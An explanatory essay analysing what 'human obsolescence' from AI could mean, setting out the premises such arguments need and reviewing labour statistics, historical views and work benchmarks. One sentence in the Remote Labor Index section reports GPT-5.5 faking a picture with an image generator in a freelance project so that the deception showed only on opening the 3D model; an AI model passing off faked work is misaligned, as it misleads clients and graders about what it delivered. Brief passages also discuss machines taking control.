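# Premises needed for arguments that AI could make humans obsolete

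## What it would mean for people to be obsolete

Human obsolescence is the idea that society will stop needing people once machines can do what people do. It is one answer to the question of what is left for people if machines can think. *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk published in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, compares artificial intelligence (AI) in scale to the industrial revolution but allows that it could amplify people's work instead of replacing it.

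People disagree partly because they use the word "obsolete" for different situations. In *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, Ross Douthat (2025) remarked to his guest, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, that people may take "human obsolescence" to mean losing a job and becoming poor. But in the future Kokotajlo forecasts, the economy booms while people lose their jobs, and companies and governments buy off the protesters with handouts, so people without work might not be poor.

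Wording can also move a forecast by decades. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, cites expert surveys that put the median date for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers at 2047. For the full automation of labour, even odds did not come until 2116. Many readers would take those for the same event. (The surveys are not recent, so the dates themselves deserve little weight. The 69-year gap is the interesting part.)

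Obsolescence can mean at least five things: a job disappears, wages fall below the cost of living, workers' share of income falls towards zero, people's contribution stops mattering, or people lose their influence over what happens. Any of these can happen without the others.

### Jobs, wages and the labour share

A job is obsolete when employers stop paying anyone to do it. Telephone companies employed many switchboard operators until automatic switching ended the occupation. The young people who would have become operators went into other work. Kokotajlo replies to such examples that a sufficiently general AI could do the other work too. That may be right, but it is a claim about all jobs, and the loss of any one job does not establish it.

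Wages need more explanation. In a competitive labour market, where many employers bid for workers and many workers look for jobs, the wage settles near the value of what one more worker adds to output. Suppose a bakery has ten bakers, and an eleventh would bring in an extra $150 a day after the owner has paid for flour and fuel. At a wage of $120 the owner gains $30 a day by hiring. So do the owners of similar bakeries nearby, and they bid against each other until the wage approaches $150. Above $150 nobody hires. The total that the ten existing bakers produce does not enter into the calculation. (Real wages stray from this: an employer with no rivals can pay less, and a union or a minimum-wage law can hold pay higher.)

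Human work is economically obsolete when its market wage is below the cost of staying alive. That wage can still be above zero. For example, someone whose work adds $5 a day to output has a market wage, but it doesn't cover food and rent. People whose work is obsolete also need not be poor. A retired woman may have no skill for which an employer would pay a living wage, but still live comfortably on her pension and shares. She can also vote and look after her grandchildren. The same market wage would be catastrophic for someone with no savings or pension.

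The labour share is the part of total income paid for human work, rather than income from owning things such as land, buildings or companies. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) measures it as the percentage of output that workers receive as compensation. Because it is a ratio, it can fall while pay rises. If total income grows from $100 to $1,000 and total pay for the same workers grows from $55 to $80, the workers are about 45 per cent better off, but the labour share drops from 55 per cent to 8 per cent. If income keeps growing and pay does not, the share approaches zero even though nobody's pay has been cut.

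A mild version of this is under way in the United States. The Tribune, in *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026), reported from preliminary official figures that output per hour rose 2.1 per cent over the year to the third quarter of 2026, while hourly pay, after inflation, rose 1.0 per cent. It also reported that the labour share fell to 53.0 per cent, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The Bureau of Labor Statistics had published similar figures for the end of 2025, with pay up 1.3 per cent over the year and the labour share at 53.8 per cent, then the record low.

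These numbers do not show that AI is making workers obsolete. The labour share is still 53 per cent, far above zero, and it has been falling for decades. *US workers' share of GDP slides to fresh record low* (Daily Sabah, 2026) attributes the long decline to forces such as weaker unions and the move of factory work to cheaper countries, and more recently to automation and "potentially" AI.

### What would happen if people stopped

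People would be practically obsolete if everything society needs done would be done at least as well without their contribution, whether or not they were still paid to work.

A wage too low to live on doesn't show that people's work is unneeded, because a wage depends on what one more worker adds, while practical obsolescence depends on what would happen if everybody stopped working. Suppose a valley has many more farmhands than its fields can use. One more farmhand adds almost nothing to the harvest, so the competitive wage may fall below what a farmhand needs to eat. The farmhands would then be economically obsolete, even though there would be no harvest if they all left.

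Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, proposed a scale in 2026 for exactly that second quantity. Writing in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she takes one sector of the economy at a time and imagines removing either all the people or all the machines. Her scale has three thresholds:

- *Adequacy*: machines alone produce something, however little.
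- *Parity*: losing the machines hurts output more than losing the people.
- *Supremacy*: removing the people raises output.

Farming has not reached adequacy. Cotra guesses that yields would fall by well over 90 per cent if farmers had to work like medieval peasants, without tractors and harvesters. But if nobody could do any farm work, the machines would sit idle and the loss would be 100 per cent. She thinks the same has been true of every major sector throughout history.

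Those two losses add up to more than 190 per cent because people and machines are complements, meaning each makes the other more productive. Suppose a farm produces 100 sacks of grain with people and machines together, 8 with people alone and none with machines alone. Ninety-two of the sacks need both a tractor and a driver, so they are lost whichever is missing and count in both losses. In general, if joint output is 100, the two losses add up to 200 minus the total of what people could produce alone and what machines could produce alone, so they come to 100 only when those separate outputs also add up to 100.

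With invented figures for the same farm, the scale runs like this:

| Stage | Together | People alone | Machines alone | Loss without people | Loss without machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farming today | 100 | 8 | 0 | 100% | 92% |
| Just past adequacy | 100 | 8 | 2 | 98% | 92% |
| Just past parity | 100 | 8 | 9 | 91% | 92% |
| Well past parity | 100 | 8 | 75 | 25% | 92% |
| Supremacy | 100 | 8 | 105 | a 5% gain | 92% |

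A sector is past parity when losing the machines would reduce output more than losing the people would, which is true whenever machines alone would produce more than people alone. On a farm where people could do very little by hand, machines meet this condition even though losing the people would still reduce the harvest by 91 per cent. A sector can therefore be past parity while people remain close to indispensable. Parity is much harder to reach in a sector where people could manage quite well without the machines. AI research is probably one such sector, since people did it for decades without AI assistants.

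Cotra is most interested in AI research. She had earlier counted it as fully automated once the leading company could dismiss all its technical staff and see progress slow by less than 25 per cent, and she now places that point somewhat beyond parity. At the time of writing, she thought AI research had not reached even adequacy, because she expected that AI agents working without human researchers or engineers would get stuck and progress would stop within weeks. She held this view loosely and said she would not be totally shocked to learn that AI had already passed the adequacy threshold. Her judgement has not been tested by experiment, and such a test seems unlikely because no company would hand its research to AI that could barely keep it going.

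Her example of supremacy is chess. If the aim is to win as many games as possible per dollar, a computer playing alone now does better than a computer and a person playing as a team. The team can hold a draw if the person defers to the machine on every move, but the person then contributes nothing and adds the expense of food. Supremacy goes slightly further than practical obsolescence, which requires only that output does not fall when people leave.

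Chess also shows that whether people are obsolete depends on what counts as output. Human players are worse than useless for winning games, but professionals still earn prize money because tournaments sell something other than the strongest possible moves.

A related idea is a self-sufficient AI population, which Cotra defined in an earlier post in Planned Obsolescence as a set of AI systems, with their chips, power plants, factories and robots, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human died. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate published by the magazine Asterisk, Cotra thought this more likely than not within ten years, while Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI, gave it less than a 10 per cent chance within twenty years and a median estimate of fifty. But even if Cotra is right, AIs that can survive without people might not be able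 to meet people's needs without human help. They could in principle keep their own power stations running, for example, but be poor substitutes for nurses.

### Losing influence

People lose influence when what they want no longer affects what governments, firms and other powerful bodies do. In *What we're doing here*, Cotra wrote that her newsletter was about a possible future in which AI makes all the most important decisions. The computer scientist David Duvenaud argued in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, that competition would push people out of important roles even if everybody wanted to keep them there.

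Being useful does not protect people from this. Cotra and Lee discussed a society in which an AI makes all the high-level decisions and people wear cameras and earpieces through which it tells them what to do with their hands. Lee thought this would be possible in theory a decade or longer before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable cost. He guessed that such a society would need tens of millions of these workers, though he hoped they would not put up with it. The society would depend on them, but nobody would ask their opinion. The retired woman with savings is in the opposite position, because no employer needs her but she has a vote and some shares.

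### Revalued, but not missed

*We Won't be Missed*, by the economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), is hard to understand for readers who confuse these senses. It studies a model economy in which machines can do every kind of valuable work, given enough compute (the computing capacity to run them). Restrepo writes that such AI "does not render human skills obsolete; it revalues them", and on the next page that in the same economy "we would not be missed".

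The first statement rests on opportunity cost, which is the value of the best alternative given up by using a resource in one way. If a man uses his only van to move his own furniture on a day when he could have earned $200 making deliveries, the move costs him $200 even though he already owns the van. Compute has an opportunity cost as long as its supply is limited. Suppose a day of AI bookkeeping takes up compute that could otherwise have produced $90 worth of other goods. A human bookkeeper who does the same work in a day frees that compute, so her day is worth $90 to an employer. Her skill still has a price, but the price now comes from the computing cost of replacing a bookkeeper rather than from the scarcity of bookkeepers.

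The second statement is about scale. In Restrepo's economy, the supply of compute keeps growing and output grows with it, while the value of what people add is capped. Suppose people and machines each add 50 units to output. Later, people still add 50 and machines add 9,950. Nobody's pay has fallen, but the labour share has dropped from 50 per cent to 0.5 per cent, and if half the workforce stayed at home, output would fall by 0.25 per cent. Restrepo observes that today the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working.

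Both statements can therefore be true, and neither amounts to obsolescence in the strict senses given above. Output would still fall a little without people, which puts this economy far past parity on Cotra's scale but short of supremacy. A wage above zero may not be enough to live on. Restrepo finds that average wages end up higher than they were before such AI, but he assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources, and some workers could lose a lot even if the average rises.

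He makes the remark about not being missed in a passage on meaning and purpose. He writes that work has given people both an income and the sense that their efforts improved other people's lives. In the economy he describes, a person could keep the income but lose that sense.

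## The argument set out in premises

People usually make the case for obsolescence in one sentence: machines can reason now, so nobody will need human workers. That sentence leaves out most of the argument. A full version has seven premises and two conclusions:

1. *Reasoning.* Machines can carry out the inference and problem-solving that work requires.
2. *Coverage.* Machines can do every kind of work people are paid for, including physical work and jobs nobody has invented yet.
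3. *Replacement.* Production as a whole can continue and grow with no human contribution.
4. *Cost.* Machines become so cheap and numerous that, wherever they can do the work, their cost holds the human wage below subsistence.
5. *Demand.* Buyers will not pay enough extra for work done by people to keep people employed at a living wage.
6. *Adoption.* Firms, governments and households will use machines wherever machines are cheaper or better, and the law will let them.
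7. Therefore human work can no longer earn a living. (From 2, 4, 5 and 6.)
8. *Dependence.* People's income, rights and influence depend on their work being needed.
9. Therefore people lose their income, rights and influence. (From 3, 7 and 8.)

An argument is valid if its conclusions must be true whenever its premises are. To check the conclusion about wages, suppose it is false, and a clerk called Maria earns a living wage in an open market. By the coverage premise, a machine could do her work. By the cost premise, her employer could get it done for less than she needs to live on. Customers won't pay enough extra to make up the difference, and neither habit nor law stops the employer from switching. So Maria can't be earning a living wage after all, and the same goes for anyone else in an ordinary job. (A few celebrities might escape. The conclusion is about people in general.)

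The step to lost influence is easier to get wrong. The farmhands in the overcrowded valley could not live on their wages, but they could still stop the harvest by striking. Anyone who argues straight from low wages to lost influence is using "needed" to mean both "worth a living wage to an employer" and "necessary for the harvest". The replacement premise fixes this, because workers cannot stop production by striking if it can carry on without anybody.

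Both conclusions follow without the reasoning premise. It matters only as evidence for coverage, because a machine that can reason is more likely to be able to do people's jobs.

Barnett's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025), published in the newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI, gives a nearly complete modern version of the argument. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as technology that can substitute for human workers in all tasks, including physical and future ones, which makes the coverage premise true by definition. He then supports the cost premise by pointing to the scarcity of things like land and energy. Even so, he guesses only a 1 in 3 chance that wages fall below subsistence within 20 years, and 2 in 3 within 100. He is unsure partly because technical progress may keep raising the value of human work. He also allows for laws that protect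 workers, customers who prefer people, and distrust of AI managers.

Barnett accepts the dependence premise only as a possibility. He thinks people could live comfortably on dividends, welfare and charity. He calls himself broadly optimistic, but he doesn't rule out people losing their wealth through expropriation or revolution.

### Islands where people are not obsolete

We can see why the argument needs each premise by imagining an island whose machines reason as well as any inhabitant, then varying the other conditions.

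Suppose the machines grow the food, generate the power and repair each other, and could carry on if every inhabitant left. They have no sense of smell, however, so only people can compose perfume. Customers would buy perfume from a machine if it could make a good one, and they buy enough perfume to give everybody on the island a decent living. Only the coverage premise fails in this case, and human work still earns an income.

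Now suppose that machines can make perfume, but each machine drifts out of adjustment after a year and only a person can readjust it. The lights would go out if the adjusters went on strike, whereas a strike by perfumers would only leave the islanders without perfume. The replacement premise fails in this case because adjusting is bottleneck work, meaning that output cannot keep growing without it. As the machines multiply, their owners bid up the adjusters' pay.

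Coverage necessarily fails on the adjusters' island too. If machines could do every kind of work, including adjusting machines, they could run all of production, so full coverage guarantees replacement. Replacement doesn't require full coverage, because production can continue without the perfumers even though no machine can do their job. Machines that can do only 99 per cent of jobs do not guarantee replacement if the remaining 1 per cent is bottleneck work.

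The cost premise fails on an island where machines can do every job, but a day of machine work costs $300 because chips are scarce. A person there can live on $40 a day. Employers will pay up to $300 a day for a person who does the work equally well, so people have jobs and live well.

If machine work costs $1 a day instead, the demand premise could fail because the islanders may still want human teachers and football players, and may pay well for them. The adoption premise could fail if the islanders don't care who does the work, but the law requires a licensed person on every vehicle and a human signature on every contract.

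The last example is an island where all the premises about work hold and nobody can earn more than $1 a day by working. Every inhabitant has a vote and owns an equal share of the machines, and nobody can sell their share. Human work is economically obsolete, but people live on their dividends and govern the island, so only the dependence premise fails.

These islands show that someone who leaves out a premise has not yet given a reason to believe the conclusion, but they do not show that any premise is false in the actual world.

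Some of the premises also make others more or less likely without proving or disproving them. Machines that can build chips and power stations will tend to make machines cheaper, so the coverage premise makes the cost premise more likely. If people keep their votes after losing their wages, they can pass laws that bring back jobs, so someone who rejects the dependence premise has a reason to doubt the adoption premise as well.

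### Which conclusion needs which premises

Which parts of the argument are required depends on the sense of "obsolete". This table has no column for the reasoning premise because no conclusion depends on it.

| Conclusion | Coverage | Replacement | Cost | Demand | Adoption | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One job disappears | That job only | No | Weaker form | That job only | That job only | No |
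| The labour share falls towards zero | No | Yes | No | Weaker form | For essential work | No |
| Wages fall below subsistence | Yes | Comes with coverage | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| People are practically obsolete | Yes, and for unpaid work | Comes with coverage | No | Weaker form | Weaker form | No |
| People lose influence (by this argument) | Yes | Comes with coverage | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

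A machine can eliminate a single job if it costs less than employing the person who does it now, even if it costs more than that person's food and rent.

The argument that labour's share of income will vanish needs fewer premises than the argument that wages will fall below subsistence. Even though no machine can do the perfumers' job, their share of income would shrink towards zero if the machines' output kept growing and the perfumers' pay did not. The only premise needed about demand is that spending on human work grows more slowly than total income. The labour share vanishes in the same way in Restrepo's model.

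The argument for practical obsolescence requires no premise about wages, but it does require that machines be ready to take over everything society needs. The coverage premise leaves out unpaid work, such as raising children, which machines would also have to be ready to do. The argument also requires that none of society's needs is specifically for a person. If children need human parents, people are not practically obsolete, no matter how well machines cook and teach.

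### Machines that do the work without understanding it

All the islands have machines that reason, and on most of them people earn a good living, so machine reasoning is not sufficient for obsolescence. It isn't necessary either, because engines displaced horses without reasoning.

The mathematician Norbert Wiener argued for an early form of the cost premise without claiming that machines think. In a passage quoted in *Lessons from the First Automation Crisis* (The American Interest, 2020), he called the automatic machine "the precise equivalent of slave labor" and concluded that anyone who competes with it must accept a slave's economic conditions. Only a few industries, including steel rolling and canning, had begun to use the new technology, but Wiener expected it to cause far worse unemployment than in the 1930s, among both white-collar and manual workers. His argument has a gap that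 many later versions share, because he assumed that people would have to compete with machines for the same work instead of finding other work.

Philosophers have argued for decades about whether computers really reason. In 1980, John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The man looks up the symbols, copies out what the rules tell him to, and passes back answers that make sense to a Chinese speaker, but he still understands no Chinese. Searle concluded that a computer doesn't understand anything merely by running a program.

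Even if Searle was right that the room doesn't understand Chinese, a company that needs answers in Chinese can still use it. The coverage premise is about whether the work gets done, so his conclusion threatens it only if a lack of understanding makes the answers worse, and customers will notice bad answers without knowing his argument. His argument could matter more to the demand premise, because someone who wants a counsellor to understand their grief might refuse a machine that produces exactly the same sentences without understanding them.

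### Four bad shortcuts

Short versions of the argument often go wrong in one of a few places.

One is the step from some tasks to all tasks: a machine has passed the lawyers' exam, so lawyers are finished, and everybody else is next. Aguilera Briones examined a related claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim passed only under definitions based on performance. Economic definitions gave no verdict, because they ask for evidence that machines actually replace labour. (Aguilera Briones scored the definitions alone, so this is an illustration more than a finding.)

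The step also leaves out work that doesn't exist yet. In the model in *The Race Between Man and Machine*, automation takes over old tasks while other technologies create new ones in which people have a comparative advantage, meaning roughly that they give up less than machines would by doing them. The paper offers this as the difference between workers and horses. This answer holds only as long as machines don't take over the new tasks as fast as they appear, and under the coverage premise, machines can do those tasks too.

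Another mistake is to assume that a machine that does better work must also be cheaper. A robot may lay bricks more evenly than any bricklayer but cost $900 a day, when a bricklayer charges $250 and customers can't see the difference. RAND's *What have computers to do with management?* (1959) argued that as people solve the technical problems of programming, the choice between a person and a computer depends less on feasibility and more on the economic and other consequences.

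A machine that is both capable and cheap may still go unused, so it is also a mistake to go from can to will. Song (2026), in *AGI and the Limits of Value Production*, models the two as separate quantities. The share of tasks that machines could do sets a ceiling, and the share that firms actually hand over climbs towards it, at a pace that depends on cost, profit and the difficulty of making the change. If machines could do 90 per cent of tasks but firms had handed over 30 per cent, people would still do the other 70. Whether human work shrinks overall then depends on how fast new kinds of work appear. (Song goes on to predict falling profits, using a strict labour theory of value in which only human work creates new value. Most economists reject that theory, but the distinction between can and will doesn't depend on it.)

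The last mistake is to assume that people who aren't needed are worthless, since worth to an employer is only one kind of worth. An article in McKinsey Quarterly claims that until about 1900 any society would have managed just as well without its "men of knowledge", though the world prided itself on having them. That is surely exaggerated, and a small educated class living off others' work isn't much of a model for a whole population. Still, if the claim is even roughly right, people have had high standing without being needed.

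### Turing expected machines to take control, but not jobs

*Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951), a talk given on the BBC radio discussion programme The '51 Society, challenged the common belief that nobody can make a machine to think for them. Turing proposed starting with a fairly simple machine and having a schoolmaster educate it. The machine would record its past choices and their outcomes, and the schoolmaster would have two keys, one for pleasure and one for pain. Turing thought such machines could simulate the behaviour of the human mind very closely.

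This defends the reasoning premise but falls well short of establishing coverage. Turing's pupil has no hands or feet, communicates by typewriter, and spends most of its time on games such as chess, Go and possibly bridge.

At the end of the talk, he assumed that the machines were possible and considered what would follow. He said that intellectuals would oppose them for fear of losing their jobs, but that this fear was probably mistaken because they would have "plenty to do" trying to keep their intelligence up to the machines' standard. He may have been joking, and he did not say who would pay them for this work.

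He then predicted that machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers". The machines wouldn't die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He therefore concluded that people should expect machines to take control at some stage, as in Samuel Butler's 1872 satirical novel *Erewhon*.

Turing thus concluded that people would lose influence, without assuming that they would become economically obsolete and without using the dependence premise. He did not consider what the machines would cost or what buyers would want. He tacitly assumed that whoever thinks best ends up in charge, which also needs an argument because the cleverest people are often not in charge. He also expected great opposition to building the machines, and did not explain how they would come into use despite it.

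### Simon expected thinking machines and full employment

Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, made claims about machines that were at least as strong as Turing's. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reproduces part of a speech he wrote with Allen Newell. Simon said there were already "machines that think, that learn, and that create", and he expected that within a "visible future" they would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind had. He therefore accepted the reasoning premise and, for mental work, something close to the coverage premise.

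Yet Simon expected people to go on working. His 1960 essay "The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?" looked ahead to 1985. In its central passage, quoted in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois, 2002), he wrote that people had kept their greatest comparative advantage in using the brain as a flexible, general-purpose problem solver, in using their senses and hands flexibly, and in using their legs to carry these abilities over rough ground. Langlois argues on economic grounds that even if engineers could build general machines, it would still make sense to build specialised ones and leave judgement and improvisation to people. That argument looks weaker now that companies sell the same general-purpose AI model for programming, bookkeeping and translation.

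Simon defended a broader claim in his 1965 book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Principle of Comparative Advantage* cites it for the idea that people and machines can both be fully employed whatever their relative productivity. Barnett objects that arguments of this kind leave out pay, since people can always find work if they will accept a low enough wage, but that wage may not buy enough food.

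Simon did have an argument about pay, which Digitopoly's *An old result on automation and wages* (2019) reconstructs. He imagined an economy with one good, which people can eat or save as capital. Making one unit takes *a* days of labour and *b* units of capital. If the wage is *w* and the interest rate is *r*, competition brings the total cost into line with the price, which is 1:

*w* × *a* + (1 + *r*) × *b* = 1

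Suppose a unit of output takes a tenth of a day's labour and half a unit of capital, and interest is 10 per cent. Capital then costs 0.55, which leaves 0.45 for labour, so the wage is 4.5 units a day. If a new method halves the labour required, the wage doubles to 9. If it instead cuts the capital to 0.4, the wage rises to 5.6. In both cases the savings go to workers, because labour is the only input in fixed supply and the interest rate doesn't change.

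Simon saw one exception, which was that a method that saves labour but needs much more capital could make capital scarce, raise interest rates sharply and lower wages. In a comment on the Digitopoly post, the economist Ben Moll wrote that his new project with Lukasz Rachel and Pascual Restrepo "breaks" the result by making the supply of capital less than perfectly elastic, so that savers supply more of it only for a higher return.

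The replacement premise makes that exception far more important. Suppose Simon's economy gains a method that uses 0.8 units of capital and no labour. At 10 per cent interest it produces a unit for 0.88, so producers compete for capital until interest reaches 25 per cent and the method only breaks even. At that rate, capital for the original method costs 0.625, which leaves 0.375 for labour, and the wage drops from 4.5 to 3.75. If the labour-free method improves until it needs only 0.55 units of capital, the wage falls to about 0.9. At 0.5 it reaches zero. Simon's optimistic result therefore depends on production continuing to need people. He accepted that machines could think, but in his equation he tacitly assumed that the replacement premise was false.

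Simon also had a limited period in mind. The economist Robert Heilbroner had reviewed the book and warned of long-run unemployment or glut. Simon replied in The New York Review of Books (1966) that he was concerned with his own generation and his children's, and that Heilbroner was welcome to worry about how people would spend an average income of $112,000 in 2046. He pointed out that unemployment was below 4 per cent after half a century of rapid technical progress, and concluded that "economic institutions, not technology" determine the level of employment.

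Food can pile up while people go hungry if wages are their only income and someone else owns the machines. Simon made this picture sound more absurd than it is. In Dissent's *The Automation Bogy*, he mocked people who feared automation for predicting that people would eat until they vomited, even though they would have no jobs and so couldn't buy food.

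## Does being able to reason mean being able to do every job?

The coverage premise applies to every kind of paid work, but reasoning is only part of most jobs. A plumber has to work out why a boiler keeps cutting out, but she also has to reach behind it, remember that the gauge on this model sticks, find out whether the customer wants a repair or a new boiler, and come back if it leaks. A machine that only diagnosed the fault would leave most of her job undone.

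Besides reasoning, a job can require physical skill, reliability, unwritten know-how, learning on the job, deciding what is wanted, and being accountable for the result. Machines still fall short of good workers in most of these, so the coverage premise isn't true yet. But the argument for obsolescence is about the future, so a shortfall that engineers can eventually fix only delays its conclusion. To reject the premise for good, a sceptic has to identify a limit that engineering can't remove.

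### Work that a client would accept

The Remote Labor Index tests AI on whole freelance projects instead of exam questions (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, *Remote Labor Index*, 2025). It is a joint project of the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI. Its 240 projects come from 358 freelancers on the hiring site Upwork (Scale Labs, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*). One client wanted an engagement ring redesigned around a different stone, and another a one-minute cartoon advertisement for a tree-care company. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200.

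The AI receives the client's brief and files and must produce the finished product. Three trained evaluators then compare it with the freelancer's work and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. They agree about 94 per cent of the time. The headline score is the share of projects that pass.

| Leading AI system | Projects passed |
|---|---|
| Manus, at the launch in 2025 | 2.5% |
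| Claude Fable 5, less than eight months later | 15.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 41.3% |

The middle score comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. *The Looming Labor Cliff*, by the analyst Hinchcliffe (2026), reports the last score from comparisons published by Anthropic, the maker of Claude. In those comparisons, Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 21.3 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 20.8 per cent.

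Scores depend heavily on who does the grading. An AI judge tried by the Center for AI Safety passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.25 per cent. In one project GPT-5.5 had faked a picture of a bathroom with an image generator, and a judge could catch this only by opening the 3D model. The set-up has also improved since the launch, when the budget was $30 a project. Fable 5 had $150 a project and a second AI criticising its drafts, so the rise in scores probably overstates how much the models themselves have improved.

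Even so, the rise is hard to reconcile with the idea that whole projects are beyond machines. Many failures at the launch were mundane and look like present shortcomings, such as videos that stopped early, files that wouldn't open, and a house whose design changed from one view to the next. But a perfect score wouldn't establish the coverage premise, because the index leaves out physical labour, projects that require talking to the client, and work whose success takes months to judge.

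Epoch AI, which published Barnett's article on wages, has tried to automate its own staff's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models regular office tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and marked them by the standards Epoch uses for people. The best two models scored 65 per cent on average. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two newest, and none met the standard for an employee. A score of 65 per cent also overstates how useful the work is, because somebody still has to find the mistakes before it goes out, such as a wrong scale on a chart with the right data.

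### Being right most of the time

METR measures AI models by their time horizon, the length of task (in skilled human working time) that a model completes with a given chance of success. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the 50 per cent horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, compared with 60 for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A later correction lowered recent models' values by up to 20 per cent. By May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, though METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. If a model passes most of the longest tasks in a test, the test can't show how long a task must be before the model fails half the time.

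Few employers would be happy with work that fails half the time, so METR also gives a horizon for 80 per cent success, which is shorter. The difference can be large. Suppose a model's chance of completing a task that takes a person *t* hours is

1 / (1 + *t*/16)

A hypothetical model might succeed half the time at tasks that take a person 16 hours, 80 per cent of the time at 4-hour tasks, and 99 per cent of the time only at tasks under ten minutes. Real models' success rates can fall faster or more slowly as tasks get longer. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), found that METR's 80 per cent horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time, was doubling about every four months. The horizon is therefore growing quickly even by a stricter standard than 50 per cent success.

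Time horizons also depend on the assumption that work which takes people longer is harder for machines. That holds fairly well in programming, but the Center for AI Safety found that success on the Remote Labor Index doesn't fall as projects get longer. Models can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled person can do quickly. A 16-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model can do any job whose tasks take people less than 16 hours.

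Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argues that success rates leave out much of what makes a worker dependable. He summarised his team's study of this in his talk at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, which AI as Normal Technology published. The team took models that three leading companies had released over about two years, ran them on two benchmarks, and grouped ten to twelve measures of reliability under four headings:

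- *Consistency*: whether the model succeeds at the same tasks every time.
- *Robustness*: whether it copes when its surroundings change slightly.
- *Calibration*: whether it can tell if it has succeeded.
- *Operational safety*: whether people can recover from its mistakes.

Accuracy rose dramatically over the period, but reliability rose by only five to ten percentage points.

To see why consistency matters, imagine a payroll firm with ten clients and a machine that gets 70 per cent of payrolls right. If it always gets the same seven clients right, the firm can hand those to the machine and keep a clerk for the other three. If it gets a random three wrong each month, the clerk has to check all ten. Narayanan says none of the agent benchmarks his team looked at distinguished between these cases.

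That fact suggests that headline scores overstate how much work machines can take over, but also that reliability may have improved slowly because developers weren't measuring it. Driverless cars show that this kind of gap can close. Timothy B. Lee recalled in his debate with Ajeya Cotra that ten years ago Waymo's software already handled 99 per cent of situations correctly, but that it was very hard to predict how long reaching 99.99 per cent would take. Waymo now has cars that work without drivers. AI as Normal Technology also treats unreliability as a temporary obstacle. Narayanan expects firms to overcome it, along with the other barriers to using AI, over a couple of decades.

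### Hands, and know-how nobody has written down

Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can perform three-quarters of physical tasks in the United States, which take up 34 per cent of all working hours, but mostly only in limited settings. Driving and warehouse jobs are highly exposed, while robots can do little of a nurse's or a general repairer's work even under tightly controlled conditions. Robots and language models together can do tasks that make up about 80 per cent of working time. The rest is highly interpersonal or requires physical skills that robots don't have.

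Each year, robots have become able to do about 2 per cent of the physical work that was previously beyond them. At that pace, half of today's remaining physical work would still be out of reach in 34 years. (The pace could easily change. Anthropic also finds that robots are competitive with people on cost for only 0.3 per cent of job tasks, but that counts against the cost premise, not this one.)

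Physical skill doesn't seem to be a lasting limit in principle, since human bodies are physical too. Lee makes the best case that machines will take a long time to match it. He points out that we can build aeroplanes but not a mechanical bird that lands on branches and is as efficient as a real one. Hands that heal when cut may similarly require a technology very different from steel and plastic.

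Tacit knowledge, which people have but can't fully write down, raises a different problem. A Reuters Breakingviews column borrows the term "messy jobs" from the economists Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu to describe bundles of tasks that machines can only partly automate. It claims that these jobs rest on knowledge that nobody can encode digitally. I think this is too strong. Apprentices learn things that aren't in any manual by watching, trying and being corrected, and a machine with cameras and hands might learn the same way. The current obstacle may be that machines don't have access to the workplaces where they could do this.

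A more serious difficulty is how well machines learn on the job. They improve quickly when success is easy to check, as in chess or code that has to pass a test. Reuters Breakingviews calls the lack of such checks in most real work a "verification bottleneck". Narayanan says people can sleep on a problem and return with a better way to represent it, which current AI systems can't do. He found that research on continual learning (getting models to keep learning after their initial training) was mostly about preventing them from forgetting.

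He presents his views as hypotheses. They give good reason to expect people to keep an advantage in unfamiliar work for now, but the human brain shows that learning from few examples and slow feedback is possible. Machines that learned to do it would also have an advantage, because once one machine has learned that the gauge sticks, its owner can copy that knowledge to all the others, while every new apprentice starts almost from nothing.

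### Deciding, executing and delivering

AI as Normal Technology divides software work into three layers. In the *decide* layer, engineers find out what customers need, write a specification, and make plans. In the *execute* layer, they write and debug the code. In the *deliver* layer, they test the program, fit it into the customer's systems, maintain it, and understand it well enough to be accountable for it. Narayanan claims that AI is compressing only the *execute* layer, which was perhaps a third of the work to begin with.

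This limits the benefit of faster coding. Suppose a project takes 30 days, with ten in each layer, and AI makes the coding ten times faster. The project now takes 21 days, so the same engineers can complete about 43 per cent more projects. Even if coding took no time, they could complete only 50 per cent more. So making coding ten times faster doesn't mean companies need only a tenth as many engineers. Narayanan thinks the outer layers may even be growing as the middle one shrinks.

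But deciding and delivering are also made up of tasks, and machines might learn those too. An AI can interview a customer, draft a specification, run tests and watch for faults. Narayanan's observation is about what AI is compressing now and doesn't show that the outer layers will stay as they are.

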